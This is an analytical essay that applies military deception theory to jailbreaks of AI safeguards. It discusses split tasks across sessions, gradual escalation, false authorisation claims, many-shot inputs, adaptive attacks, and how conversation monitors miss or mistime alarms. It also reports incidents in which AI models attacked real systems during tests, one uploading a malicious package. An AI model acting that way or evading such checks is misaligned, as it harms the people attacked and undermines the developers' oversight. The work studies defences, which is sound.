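Retraining a private copy of a model to remove its refusals deceives nobody, but an attacker who uses a developer's retraining service may disguise harmful training examples as harmless ones. This deception targets the developer's screening, and repackaging describes it well.

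Open persuasion is the hardest case to classify. If a user argues that certain information ought to be free, states nothing false and is frank about what the information is for, there is no deception. A model that complies has made a bad decision despite being accurately informed. More often, presumably, the user leaves out the purpose. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, whose scheme the National Research Council summarises, count omissions as a form of deception. Bell and Whaley would call this omission hiding with little or no showing. Daniel and colleagues would call it cover, which they treat as only part of deception. Two users could therefore send identical arguments, and only the one with a purpose to hide would be deceiving the model.

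Jailbreaks that use persuasion therefore cannot be sorted from their text alone, because the text does not show whether they are deceptions, let alone which type.

### How AI researchers sort the same attacks

AI researchers have also classified jailbreaks in many ways. An obvious way is by the level of language the attacker changes, from single characters through words and sentences to the framing of a whole conversation. Two people classifying the same text this way should usually agree. But the level explains little about why an attack works, and an attacker can use a trusted voice or a false purpose at almost any level.

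In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two causes of failure in *Jailbroken*. The first is competing objectives, where a model's training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend beyond its safety training, so it can understand and answer kinds of requests it seldom learned to refuse. The models of that time are long out of date, but the distinction is still useful here. Masking depends on mismatched generalisation, since the safeguard fails to recognise the harmful request. When objectives compete, a model may recognise a harmful request and still comply, and the theory of deception is much less useful for explaining such failures.

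A more detailed scheme comes from Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, a 2026 survey of 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers. They complain that most earlier surveys sort attacks by how people carry them out, such as the wording strategy or the degree of automation, and so give little guidance on why the attacks succeed. They sort by the weakness an attack exploits, and name four:

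- **Out-of-distribution inputs** are of a kind that was rare in training, such as text in a language with little written material.
- **Implicit patterns** are human habits that the model absorbed from its training text. The remedy the survey suggests, training on examples of role-play and appeals to authority, indicates what sort of habits these are.
- **Attention dilution** exploits the limited attention a model can give to each part of an input. The survey defines it by two ratios, the length of the finished input compared with the bare request, and the attention going to distracting parts compared with the harmful part.
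- **Prefix dependency** arises because a model writes its answer piece by piece and does not normally go back to reconsider. A reply that begins by complying tends to continue that way.

Some of these categories match Whaley's types fairly well. Rare languages, which count as masking in the table above, are out-of-distribution inputs here. Clutter and distraction, which Whaley divides between dazzling and decoying, both fall under attention dilution. Mimicking and repackaging mostly correspond to implicit patterns. Prefix dependency has no counterpart, because it concerns how the target produces an answer, and Whaley's types describe only what the target perceives.

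The four weaknesses in the survey often overlap. Zhou and colleagues give 31 of the 43 methods more than one label. They assign implicit patterns to 34 methods, attention dilution to 28, prefix dependency to 14 and out-of-distribution inputs to 9. So a classification by mechanism does not put each attack in a single category either, which makes Whaley's insistence on pairs look less eccentric.

The comparison with military deception would fail if most jailbreaks did not contain a false story. The survey describes 35 of the methods as using natural language and 8 as using disturbed or nonsensical text, a group that includes some encodings as well as computer-optimised strings. This mildly supports the comparison, but fluent text need not tell a false story, and the figures count published methods, which may differ from those attackers use.

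The National Research Council noted a similar split in the study of human deception in 1991. Heuer had based his taxonomy on the psychological biases that make people vulnerable to deception, while others, including Whaley, grouped deceptions that resembled one another. The Council saw merit in both approaches but thought it might be wiser to begin with resemblances. Zhou and colleagues want AI researchers to move from resemblances to causes. Applying Whaley's typology to jailbreaks means going back to resemblances, so the typology needs some other benefit to justify its use.

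Rowe (2004) made much the same criticism in *A Model of Deception during Cyber-Attacks on Information Systems*. He thought the six types identified the effects of deception well but did not explain how it occurs. He proposed an alternative from linguistics, in which every action has roles, such as who performs it, with what tool, for what purpose and at what time. A deception changes how the target perceives one or more of these roles. For example, an intruder who poses as a system administrator conceals the agent and the purpose. Rowe began with 32 roles, discarded those that made no sense between an attacker and a computer, and scored the rest for usefulness in attack and defence.

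Rowe's scores were expert judgements about the networks of 2004. Swamping a resource with tasks got the top mark for attackers, while posing as a legitimate user got only 4 out of 10. Posing as someone trustworthy would presumably score higher against a language model, which has to assess users' claims about themselves. Rowe's roles make some distinctions that Whaley's types miss. A false job title changes the agent, a false research project changes the purpose, and a fictional setting changes what kind of action the request appears to be, but all three might count as repackaging in Whaley's scheme.

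### What the military typology adds

Whaley's scheme is useful mainly because it directs analysts to both halves of an attack, what it hides and what it shows. Researchers tend to name a jailbreak after its more striking half, such as role-play or encoding. Asking what a role-play attack hides, or what an encoded request is presented as, can reveal another component that they could remove separately in a test. If an attack works just as well without its false story, then its success depended on what it hid.

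The scheme also covers more than the text of a prompt. Zhou and colleagues limit their taxonomy to text because images act on different components, but Bell and Whaley's types apply to any route by which a target perceives something. They can describe a false image, a forged document, or an invented company that applies for access to a less restricted model. The target of the forged document or the invented company may be a member of staff, and Bell and Whaley's theory then applies with very little adjustment.

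Sorting jailbreaks by what they hide and show is less helpful for deciding what to repair. Zhou and colleagues can match each weakness to a remedy; for out-of-distribution inputs, for example, the remedy is safety training in more languages. A developer who knows that an attack is repackaging still doesn't know whether the classifier or the refusal training failed to stop it.

If Whaley's ranking held for jailbreaks, it would help predict their success as well as describe them. Comparing success rates from different papers is a poor way to check this because, as Zhou and colleagues note, most benchmarks set no standard test configuration for jailbreaks. A fair comparison would keep the requests, number of attempts and grader the same and vary only the type. FAR.AI's method of breaking jailbreaks into building blocks and recombining them could be adapted for this if someone labelled the blocks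 by Whaley's types before looking at the results.

A single order may also not hold for every safeguard. A rare language might get a request past a small classifier but not past a model thoroughly trained to refuse in that language. Imitating a trusted voice might fool the model but have no effect on an output classifier, because that classifier looks at the answer. It may be more useful to predict a separate order for each layer.

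### Ambiguity and the safeguard's default

The six types describe what a deceiver does, while the distinction between ambiguity (A-type) and misleading (M-type) deception describes the state of mind the deceiver wants to produce. Bell and Whaley define dazzling as reducing the target's certainty about a real pattern, so it suits A-type deception. Mimicking and inventing, if they work, leave the target sure of something false, which is the aim of M-type deception.

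The CIA's *Deception Maxims* uses a simple game to show what each is worth. An attacker chooses one of n sites to attack, and a defender chooses one to guard. The attack succeeds unless they choose the same site. If all n sites are equally credible, the defender guesses right with probability 1/n, so the attacker succeeds with probability (n − 1)/n. Neither side can do better by favouring a site, because the other could exploit that preference.

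With two credible sites the attacker succeeds half the time, with three about 67% of the time, and with ten 90%. A-type deception helps the attacker by adding credible sites, which confuses the defender. M-type deception misleads the defender into guarding one wrong site, and then the attacker always succeeds, however many sites there are. The advantage of misleading over confusing is therefore 1/n, where n is the number of credible sites. That is 50 percentage points with two sites, but only 10 with ten.

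Sherman's campaign had two options, so in the game he would succeed about half the time. According to Bell and Whaley, he surprised the Confederates about the place of attack in every engagement but one. Either the Confederates guessed badly, or Sherman could see where they had placed their troops before he chose, which is not possible in the game.

The game does not carry over directly to a safeguard, because a safeguard can guard more than one place at once. Suppose a request has n equally credible readings, only one of them harmful. A general with one army can't defend n beaches, but a safeguard can block every reading by refusing the request. The drawback is over-refusal, since most people who send such a request may mean something harmless. Uncertainty therefore hurts the defender automatically in the military game, while in an AI system its effect depends on how the developer has configured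 the safeguard to handle uncertain cases.

Suppose a safeguard estimates the probability that a request is harmful and refuses if the estimate is above a threshold t. With n equally credible readings, one of them harmful, the estimate is 1/n, so the request gets through once n is at least 1/t. The attacker needs two credible readings if t is 50% and ten if t is 10%. But if the estimates are accurate, nine out of ten requests that score 10% are harmless, so a developer who sets t at 10% will turn away many legitimate users. An M-type deception brings the estimate close to zero and gets past either threshold.

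Ambiguity therefore helps a jailbreaker only if the safeguard allows doubtful requests by default. Developers have moved away from that default in some areas. For example, Anthropic accepted more false alarms from its classifiers for Fable 5.1. Developers can also give doubtful requests a weaker answer instead of a full answer or none, an option that the general in the game lacks. The earlier arrangement for Fable 5 did this by sending some queries to a less capable model.

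A developer could test this by lowering the threshold step by step. Attacks that rely on clutter and competing readings should fail before those that rely on a convincing false identity or purpose. That result would also support Whaley's low opinion of dazzling and decoying, at least for cautious safeguards.

A human analyst who cannot read a message usually knows it, but a classifier scores every input and may label a text harmless with high confidence even when it has failed to interpret it. An attack that would only confuse a person could therefore make the classifier confidently wrong. Clutter would then be dazzling in method but M-type in effect. If clutter keeps working as the threshold falls, this would be the first explanation to check.

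### A test with two raters

These predictions mean little unless different people can apply the typology in the same way, and the National Research Council's question about independent judges is fairly easy to answer for jailbreaks. An evaluator could draw a random sample of 200 attempts, including failures, from its own test records and ask two people, perhaps one from military deception and one from AI security, to sort them independently. For each attempt, they would name a way of hiding and a way of showing, or mark either as absent. They would also need the option of marking an attempt as not deceptive.

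Zhou and colleagues used a similar procedure for their own scheme. Three authors independently labelled each method using written definitions, then resolved their differences by discussion. That is a sensible way to produce a table, but to test a typology, it is more important to know how often the raters agreed before the discussion, because the discussion removes any disagreement.

Raw agreement also overstates how reliable the sorting is, because two people who sort at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa is a common correction. If p₀ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ). It is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

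Suppose the two raters choose one main type for each attempt and agree on 70% of them. If both use the six types equally often, chance agreement is about 17% and kappa is 0.64, which most researchers would consider decent. With 200 attempts, sampling error could move kappa by about 0.08 either way. If both raters instead put 70% of the attempts under repackaging and spread the rest evenly, chance agreement rises to 51%, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.39. This is a real possibility, because so many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in something harmless.

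The raters should also sort the same attempts by the four weaknesses in Zhou and colleagues' survey. If they agree about equally well on both schemes, the evaluator can check which set of labels better predicts which attempts got through and which layer failed. If they agree on what the attempts hide but not on what they show, it would make sense to keep only the hiding labels. Raters are most likely to disagree about fiction, persuasion and encoded requests, so they should see written rules for those before they start.

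## Do attacks succeed by confirming what a safeguard already expects?

Whaley's six types describe how a deceiver builds a false story, but not which stories a target will accept. Military theorists are fairly confident that a deceiver does best with a story the target already believes, because it is easier to sustain a belief than to change one. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a US Army manual on battlefield deception, lists this rule, known as Magruder's principle, first among ten maxims for planners.

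Its main example is Normandy. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers expected the Allies to land at the Pas de Calais, and the Allies knew this from decoded German messages. The planners of Fortitude South therefore only had to maintain a belief the Germans already held, even after troops had started landing in Normandy. Daniel and colleagues report that the deceivers expected the ruse to end quickly, once the size of the Normandy landing became clear. When the Germans went on waiting for a second invasion, the Allies kept up the threat for nearly two months.

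For the deception to work, the Germans had to believe that the Allies had enough troops to invade, as well as expect a landing at the place it threatened. The Cockade plan of 1943 had also threatened the French coast, but German intelligence thought the forces in Britain were too small to invade that summer. In 1944 the Allies had 35 to 40 divisions available for a landing, so they simulated a force twice that size.

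Whaley's database gives the principle some support. Of 131 deceptions, 110 (84%) played on something the victim already believed. Surprise followed in 106 of those 110 (96%) and in 17 of the other 21 (81%). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so a gap this large would rarely appear if preconceptions made no difference. But the comparison rests on eight failures, four in each group. If a coder had counted one of the four failures in the smaller group as a surprise, the p-value would rise to about 0.08. Deceptions that didn't play on an existing belief also usually achieved surprise.

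Hindsight may explain part of the gap. A historian who knows that a ruse worked will look for the belief that made it work, and will usually find one. Daniel and colleagues add that it is especially hard to show that deceptions of this kind had an effect, since the target might have kept its false belief anyway. Before the 1973 war, for instance, the Arab states planted signs of calm for the Israelis, who may have been complacent already.

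Bayes' rule gives a better reason to believe the principle. Under this rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a belief by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the Germans put the odds of Calais over Normandy at 4 to 1. To keep them there, a deceiver needs only enough false evidence to cancel the true evidence for Normandy. To reverse the odds to 1 to 4, the deceiver would need evidence sixteen times as probable under Normandy as under Calais. The same asymmetry holds for anything that combines prior expectations with new evidence, as a classifier roughly does.

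According to Daniel and Herbig, a deceiver can reinforce a target's expectations, reverse them or create new ones. Each approach suggests a different prediction about AI safeguards. The predictions below are inferences from the military theory.

### Reinforcing an expectation

Most people who ask an AI system for help are honest and have an ordinary reason. If a model's training reflects this, an attacker can make a request that looks like theirs without having to change what the model expects. Demanding that the model take on a new identity with no rules does require such a change, so ordinary-looking requests should keep working for attackers long after developers have learned to block these more theatrical ones.

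Suppose one in 1,000 requests on a sensitive subject is harmful. If an attacker's request looks like all the others, a well-calibrated safeguard will put the chance of harm at 0.1%. If demands for a new identity are 200 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, it should put the chance at about 17% for a request that contains one.

The prediction also has a simpler, economic basis. A developer can train a model to ignore demands that it adopt a new identity and lose almost no usefulness, because few honest users need it to do so. But a model that refused everything resembling ordinary work would be useless. Attacks disguised as ordinary work could therefore keep succeeding for longer than theatrical ones, even if models had no expectations at all.

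British deceivers learned a similar lesson from the invasion of North Africa in 1942. Their story that the build-up at Gibraltar was reinforcement for Malta worked, but their threats to Norway and northern France convinced nobody. Daniel and colleagues cite one expert's estimate that a deception story should be 80 to 90% true. A harmful request disguised as work can easily meet that standard, since the job, the vocabulary and most of the questions can be genuine and only the purpose false.

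A proper test would run the same styles of jailbreak against successive models over several years, but nobody seems to have published such a series for the leading systems. The closest study, *Guarding the Guardrails* by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, tested one model at one point in time. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Their nine tasks ranged from eliciting biased statements to extracting a hidden word, and 185 of their 1,364 conversations (14%) succeeded.

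Presenting a request as something low-risk, such as academic research, was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. More students tried this technique on its own than any other, so it had more chances to succeed, which weakens the result as support for the prediction. A well-known family of new-identity prompts from the early days of ChatGPT worked in 7 of 22 attempts (32%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 53%, but these older prompts clearly still worked sometimes on this model.

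This finding doesn't count heavily against the prediction, which is about what developers eventually train away, because a small university model has presumably had much less of that training than a commercial one. The finding also suggests that if new-identity demands have faded elsewhere, it's because developers worked against them.

Evidence about what still works on current systems supports this idea a little more. Mythos 5.1 is relatively susceptible to unverifiable claims of authorisation. Since only approved organisations can use Mythos, a false claim of permission confirms what the model has reason to expect. Prompt injection also fits the pattern. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) bases its injection tests on the strongest attack in AgentDojo, a test suite from 2024. That attack presents the planted instruction as coming from the user,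 the source a model expects.

So ordinary disguises do seem to have lasted into 2026. Whether theatrical ones have declined, and by how much, remains poorly documented.

### Reversing an expectation

After the Allied victories in North Africa, it was obvious to both sides that Sicily was the next target. Churchill remarked that anybody but a damn fool would know it. The Allies had to persuade the Germans to abandon a correct belief. One of their methods was Operation Mincemeat, which used a corpse disguised as a courier to deliver false plans pointing to Sardinia. Rumours and other signs supported them. Hitler initialled the intelligence report on the plans and changed his orders immediately afterwards.

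Daniel and colleagues connect this success to psychological experiments. People were most likely to change their minds when they received a lot of contrary information at once or within a short time. The information also had to be credible and relevant to the problem. People who were alert but not rushed were the most open to it, which fits Heuer's warning that alertness does not reliably protect a target.

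Even so, Mincemeat left the Germans confused about where and when the attack would come, rather than certain of Sardinia, and they spread their forces more thinly. This is closer to an A-type result than an M-type one. According to the US Army manual, the planners dropped simulated threats to France and two small islands because so many threats would have been hard for the Germans to believe. They also worried that Sicily would stand out as almost the only place not under threat.

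Reversals are much rarer than reinforcements in the cases Daniel and colleagues collected. One likely reason is that reversing an enemy's belief is difficult. Another is that a deceiver who can choose will usually pick a plan that fits what the enemy already believes.

A possible AI counterpart to Mincemeat is a very long input filled with examples of an AI system answering harmful requests. A model with refusal training starts with a strong tendency to refuse, and the examples supply a mass of contrary evidence at once. Giarrusso and colleagues attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without retraining. The comparison is conjecture and has two weaknesses. The definition of these attacks doesn't require the examples to be credible, as the courier's papers had to be. Mincemeat also changed a belief about the world, whereas the examples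 may only change what sort of text the model produces next.

Length alone could also explain why the attacks succeed. Zhou and colleagues list attention dilution as a separate weakness, and a long input dilutes attention whatever it contains. A tester could compare the examples with the same amount of harmless, unrelated text. If the unrelated text worked just as well, the comparison with Mincemeat would fail. If only the examples worked, the tester could scatter them among ordinary exchanges to see whether concentration matters, as it did in the psychological experiments.

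If the comparison holds, these attacks should also be among the easier ones to block, because an attacker needs a lot of conspicuous evidence to reverse an expectation. Few honest users have reason to send a model hundreds of examples of harmful answers, so a classifier that flagged such prompts would rarely block legitimate work.

### Creating an expectation

On 12 February 1942, the German warships *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen* dashed through the English Channel from Brest. British coastal radar failed to detect them because the Germans were jamming it. Jamming would normally have been a warning in itself, but the British had grown used to it. R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence, admitted that the Germans had "subtly increased the intensity" until the radar was almost useless, without anyone noticing. In the US Army manual's slightly different account,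 the Germans jammed the radar at the same time every day, and the operators blamed the atmosphere.

The Royal Air Force created an expectation by repetition alone. For some time before its attack on the German rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, it sent fast Mosquito bombers along the same route to Berlin. On the night of the attack, eight Mosquitoes flew that route again and drew 203 German fighters to Berlin. The British lost 40 of the 597 bombers they sent to Peenemünde. A postwar German account claimed that the British would have lost another 160 without the diversion.

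Gradual change works because people often compare a signal with the recent past. Suppose jamming grows by 5% a day, and an operator notices only a change of 20% or more. If the operator compares each day with the day before, the growth will never be noticed, although the jamming will be more than four times as strong after 30 days. Comparing each day with the first instead would reveal the growth on its fourth day.

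The CIA's *Deception Maxims* also says that a deceiver should put off any act that reveals the real intention until the last possible moment, and the Army manual repeats this rule. The delay keeps the target believing the false story for longer, and if the target sees through it at the end, there is little time left to react.

For AI systems, this predicts that checks which judge one message at a time will miss two kinds of attack. In gradual escalation, a user begins with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden subject in small steps. In a split task, the user divides a harmful project into parts that each look innocent. The prediction is stronger for split tasks, because a well-divided task may contain no harmful message. Gradual escalation usually ends in a harmful request, which a check on that message alone could in principle catch.

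The prediction is true almost by definition when a task is perfectly divided. If every part is harmless by itself, a check that sees only one part can stop the task only by refusing harmless requests. We need evidence to know how much attackers gain in practice from dividing a task, and how much of that gain a defender can remove by looking at more than one message.

### How much attackers gain from spreading a request out

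In the study by Giarrusso and colleagues, students succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations when they used only gradual escalation. They succeeded in 7 of 110 when they made direct requests with no technique, and in fewer than 12 of 51 when they used only low-risk framing. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the students chose their own techniques and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

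*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) provides the best evidence on split tasks because it kept the divided task the same and varied only how the parts were delivered. It tested nine models on two harmful projects, one involving phishing and the other a simple incendiary weapon. An automated attacker either put all the parts in one prompt, sent them one after another in a single conversation, or gave each part to a new session with no access to the others. Each combination of model, project and delivery method was run 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A language model scored the combined results against a checklist, and a run counted as a success if it achieved at least half of the items.

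| How the attacker delivered the parts | What the model could see | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The whole project at once | 18.7% |
| Several turns of one conversation | The project as it built up | 26.0% |
| Separate sessions | One part only | 37.4% |

Success doubled between the first row and the last, and about three fifths of the increase came from the move to separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failed runs as the delivery became more spread out. This suggests that the models had been detecting the project when enough of it was visible.

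However, the method of delivery had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with separate sessions, most runs failed. Two projects are too few to show how large the effect would be for other kinds of harm, and an attacker whose run achieved half the checklist might still not have a working product.

Each part of the phishing project looked like ordinary office work. Splitting a task therefore also reinforces an expectation, because the model in each session receives what looks like a normal job from a normal user. The model is not mistaken about its own part, and only the developer, who would object to the whole project, is misled.

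### Whether whole conversations are easier to judge

The obvious remedy is to give the safeguard more information. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) does this within a single session. It describes a monitor that tracks how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, what information the user has collected so far, and whether the model's refusals and hedges are weakening. Tracking movement from the original purpose is like a radar operator comparing each day's jamming with the first day's.

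Its benchmark contains 600 risky sessions and 600 harmless ones of the same length and on the same topics, so a monitor can't score well just by reacting to sensitive subjects. The framework defines its failures as ones that no single-message check can detect, so the benchmark can compare whole-session monitors with one another but cannot show how often real attacks take this form.

A strong model that reads everything a user wrote in a conversation can still miss an attack. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether each user was attempting one. It recognised 66% of them, and 78% when its instructions included a list of known techniques. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a current one might do better. The sample contained no harmless conversations, so the list could have increased false alarms too.

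Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor designs on about 6,200 transcripts, including split tasks, prompt injections and harmless transcripts for comparison. Some monitors saw only the AI agent's current message, and others read the full history. The split tasks had between three and thirteen parts. In some transcripts, the researchers inserted harmless requests between the parts. They took this method from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who had found that it made the attack harder to recognise.

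Monitors that judged what the agent was doing performed well on the usual measure, which is how often a harmful transcript gets a higher score than a harmless one. They scored about 95% on split tasks and about 99% on injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 52% on injections, barely better than chance.

The results were much worse when timing counted. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal, and credited a monitor only if its first alarm fell inside that window. Every monitor did poorly on split tasks by this measure, even though the typical window was ten messages long. An earlier alarm interrupts work that is still harmless, and a later one may come too late, for example after the agent has sent stolen data. A deceiver who follows the CIA's rule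 about order would aim for late alarms. But an AI model wrote these transcripts, including the replies from the agent's tools, so they may be easier or harder to judge than transcripts of real attacks.

Giving a monitor more history does not always help it catch an attack. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a piece of software. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, and the only one that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs. Pramod and colleagues also cite separate work that found monitors often do better when they see less. A longer transcript contains more evidence, but also more harmless material that can hide it.

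### Tracking a user across sessions

Whole-conversation monitors still cannot detect an attack spread across several conversations. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) proposes a second model that looks for connections between sessions. Because that model cannot process everything a user has written, a ranking system keeps only the most suspicious fragments in a fixed-size memory.

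Isak and Dressman object that nobody can know in advance which fragments will matter. A login page looks harmless until the same user also obtains the other parts of a phishing kit. In their tests, a detector that compressed a user's history in this way became less accurate when harmless sessions diluted the evidence or when an attacker flooded the history with duplicates.

Their alternative keeps a record for each user. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. Each session then gets a row of zeros and ones showing which of those capabilities the user obtained, and the system combines the rows so that a one is never erased. If an attack needs n capabilities and the user has obtained k of them, the system raises an alarm when k/n passes a chosen threshold. Harmless sessions add only zeros, so they cannot lower k/n.

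A permanent record prevents dilution, but it may also cause false alarms. Suppose an honest web developer has a 1% chance of obtaining some listed capability in any one session. After 200 sessions, the chance that it is on the developer's record is about 87%. Letting entries expire would reduce false alarms, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

The record also depends on knowing which sessions belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses one account and leave the harder case to future work, though they note that recent threat reports describe attackers who spread their work over several accounts. The military prediction therefore applies to checks on accounts too. Checking one message at a time misses what a conversation would reveal, and checking one conversation at a time misses what an account would reveal. An attacker with ten accounts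 can likewise exploit a check that covers only one account at a time.

### A false premise with no deceiver

An expectation can mislead an AI system even when nobody intends it to. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find information hidden on a practice machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) put most of the blame on this false premise and called the resulting belief arguably reasonable.

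Anthropic revised that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also covers a fourth case. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. Their position was similar to Stalin's in 1941, in that they already held a false belief and the contrary evidence arrived piece by piece. But nobody had set out to mislead the models, so this was not deception as Daniel and colleagues define it.

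The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence the model had encountered to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%.

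The 79% and the 1% are not fully comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original was working on a task. But unless the two counts cover different material, at least half of the evidence must have looked real in isolation and simulated in context, as Magruder's principle would predict.

Anthropic also paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to upload the package, the model acknowledged the possibility about 88% of the time. This fell to about 15% some 180 actions later and to nearly zero when it published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real kept growing. Anthropic suspects that the model's earlier actions biased its reading of the evidence, a tendency also found in human decision-makers.

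The premise could also mislead a safeguard. Anthropic tested newer monitors on the records, including some that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. Those monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, including the classifiers on Fable 5, would have blocked it.

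### Beliefs or gaps in training?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still reject the theory, arguing that a model has no beliefs to confirm or reverse and that a jailbreak is just an input its refusal training did not cover.

The disagreement matters only if the two views predict different things. The expectation view requires only that the model have something like an estimate of who is asking and why, and that its answer depend on it. The predictions in the table are inferences.

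| Question | If expectations explain success | If training gaps explain success |
|---|---|---|
| Which disguises work best? | Those closest to ordinary, harmless requests | Those furthest from anything in the safety training |
| What happens if an attacker rewords the same false purpose? | It works about as well | It may work much better or much worse |
| How far does retraining on one disguise carry over? | To other disguises with the same false purpose | Mainly to similar wording |
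| What does evidence against the story do? | It changes the answer, whatever form the evidence takes | It helps only if the model learned to react to that form |

Giarrusso and colleagues' results partly support both views. Encoded and obscured requests, which look nothing like ordinary ones, had the lowest success rate of the seven attack families, at 9%. That favours the expectations view, although a small model may fail to decode such requests. But strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search look even less like ordinary text, and they had the highest rate, at 24%. Gaps in training explain their success much better than any false story could.

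Anthropic's experiments test the last row of the table more directly, because the researchers edited the evidence each model saw and reran it from the same point. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. When asked, the model usually answered that the company was real but that it had authorisation. Further proof that the company was real barely changed how often the model continued to engage with the company's system (67% of runs, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading data, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The behaviour therefore seems to depend on the model's belief that the attack was authorised.

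Mythos 5 behaved differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, evidence of a real internet raised the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had anything like a belief about its surroundings, changing what it wrote about that belief was not enough to change its actions. An unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

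The timing of a correction also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely, including the one with Opus 4.7. A general who learns that an attack is forbidden normally remembers it three decisions later, but a correction had less effect on these models when it was less recent. A safeguard that relies on correcting a false premise should therefore do so immediately before the model acts.

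## What do attackers gain by testing a safeguard first and holding back what works?

A deceiver who wants to exploit a target's expectations has to guess what they are, and feedback lets the deceiver correct a wrong guess. Daniel and colleagues regard feedback as the ultimate asset for adapting a deception, because the effect that matters is in the opponent's mind, which the deceiver cannot observe. With good feedback, a deceiver can keep a successful story going for longer, build on a misunderstanding that nobody planned, or drop a failing story before wasting scarce agents and equipment on it.

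### What Ultra showed the British

In the Second World War, the British got their best feedback from Ultra, their code name for intelligence from decoded German messages. When they decoded a message quickly enough to use it in an operation, they could read how Hitler and his staff were responding to British lies. John Bevan, who directed British deception, gave Ultra full credit for keeping the more complicated stories going. The British also controlled Germany's spies in England, and the questions that German intelligence sent to those spies revealed what it was worried about.

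The British could also misread Ultra. In 1944 a northern branch of the Fortitude plan threatened an invasion of Norway, and decoded messages showed German divisions staying there instead of moving to France. The British took this as a sign that the threat was working. But the divisions had other reasons to stay, since Hitler had feared for Norway for years and had built up a large garrison there long before the deception began. Daniel and colleagues (1980) still gave the Allied threats some of the credit for keeping them there.

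The British had read the messages correctly but got the cause wrong. German troops would probably have stayed in Norway whether or not their commanders believed the story, so their staying was weak evidence of belief, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Reinforcements moving to Norway would have been much better evidence.

A jailbreaker can make the same mistake by crediting a false story for an answer the model would have given anyway. The mistake matters little to the attacker, who gets the same answer either way. It could do more harm to a developer, who may train the model to reject that story and leave the real weakness unfixed.

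### One attempt or thousands

Wartime planners badly needed feedback because they could not invade Normandy twice to compare cover stories. A jailbreaker can try again. Even a method with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each independent try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries, and over 99% in 5,000.

The tries are rarely quite independent. A model that refuses because it has recognised a harmful request will probably recognise it next time too, so an attacker who just repeats the request gains less than the formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each refusal can gain much more. Suppose a lock has ten switches, each up or down, and opens for only one of the 1,024 settings. Opening it takes about 512 tries on average if each failure shows only that the lock is still shut, but about ten if the lock clicks whenever one more switch is right. An attacker who can tell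 which part of a story caused a refusal has a similar advantage.

When Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences, attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or automated searches that weren't designed with the defence in mind. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks and more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found a way through in every scenario, while the fixed attacks failed in all of them.

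Three of the defences added instructions to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that succeeded when these instructions were in place. The instructions could block a fixed set of attacks but did not protect against new ones.

These results describe a worst case. The attackers had plenty of computing power because the aim was to learn whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. They also faced each defence on its own, whereas commercial systems combine several. Still, commercial systems show a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's experts, who adjust after each refusal, found weaknesses in every system they tested, while FAR.AI's search, which left out that kind of attacker, did not succeed on two models. The comparison is rough because the two groups tested different models.

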